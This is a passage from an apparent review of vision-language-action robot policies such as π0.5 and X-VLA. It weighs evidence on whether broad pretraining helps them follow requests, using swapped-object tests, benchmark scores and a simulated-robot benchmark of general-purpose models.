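The criticism of success rates is right, and recording which object the robot grasps first partly answers it by separating the choice of object from the handling. Researchers have also begun the other tests. Zhou and colleagues removed the target, Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, and Xu's test with full and empty cartons is close to the heavier-cup test. In each case, the policies mostly behaved as they usually do.

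Two parts of the argument are weaker. Chen, Manchester and Chen claim that web images and text can't in principle teach physical properties, but plenty of text describes what is heavy or slippery, and their own test relies on such words. They also divide failures into misunderstanding and poor execution, which leaves out π0.5's trouble with the swapped soup. The network connects the word with the soup in the image, and the arm can often grasp the soup there, but another signal directs the movement.

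### Whether broader pretraining helps

Their aim is to show that nobody has isolated what pretraining contributes, not that it is useless. The closest comparison is between π0 and π0.5. Only π0.5, which had broader pretraining, sometimes reached swapped objects. This suggests that breadth preserves the link between names and objects, though the models also differ in other ways.

Scores on standard benchmarks add little evidence that a policy has learned a task's goal. X-VLA, a model with 900 million parameters and broad pretraining, passed 92 of 96 trials on SimplerEnv's robot-arm tasks. Jiang, Tan and colleagues trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task on 120 demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions close to the test's, and these policies passed 91 of the 96 trials.

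Several failures remain after broad training. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* that open VLAs often struggle when the meaning of a request changes, despite pretraining on internet-scale language data. With objects anywhere on the table, π0.5 ended near the requested object in 16% of trials and SmolVLA in 4%, which is better but still poor. In the physical tests by Huang, Shao and colleagues, a version of π0.5 trained on many more demonstrations followed the new request in 18 of 20 trials on each of two tasks that named objects. It succeeded in 11 of 20 trials when the request changed from the right cup to the left, and in none of 20 when it had to open the door labelled with an apple instead of a banana.

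General-purpose models, which have far broader training, tend to fail differently from a robot that neatly delivers the wrong object. *LIBERO-Agent* (2026) had seven of them control a simulated robot directly. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 45.0 out of 100. It was excellent at identifying the target and did well on easy short tasks, but was less reliable on harder and longer ones. Its remaining failures were increasingly failures of skill, either errors of geometry or later steps that undid earlier ones.
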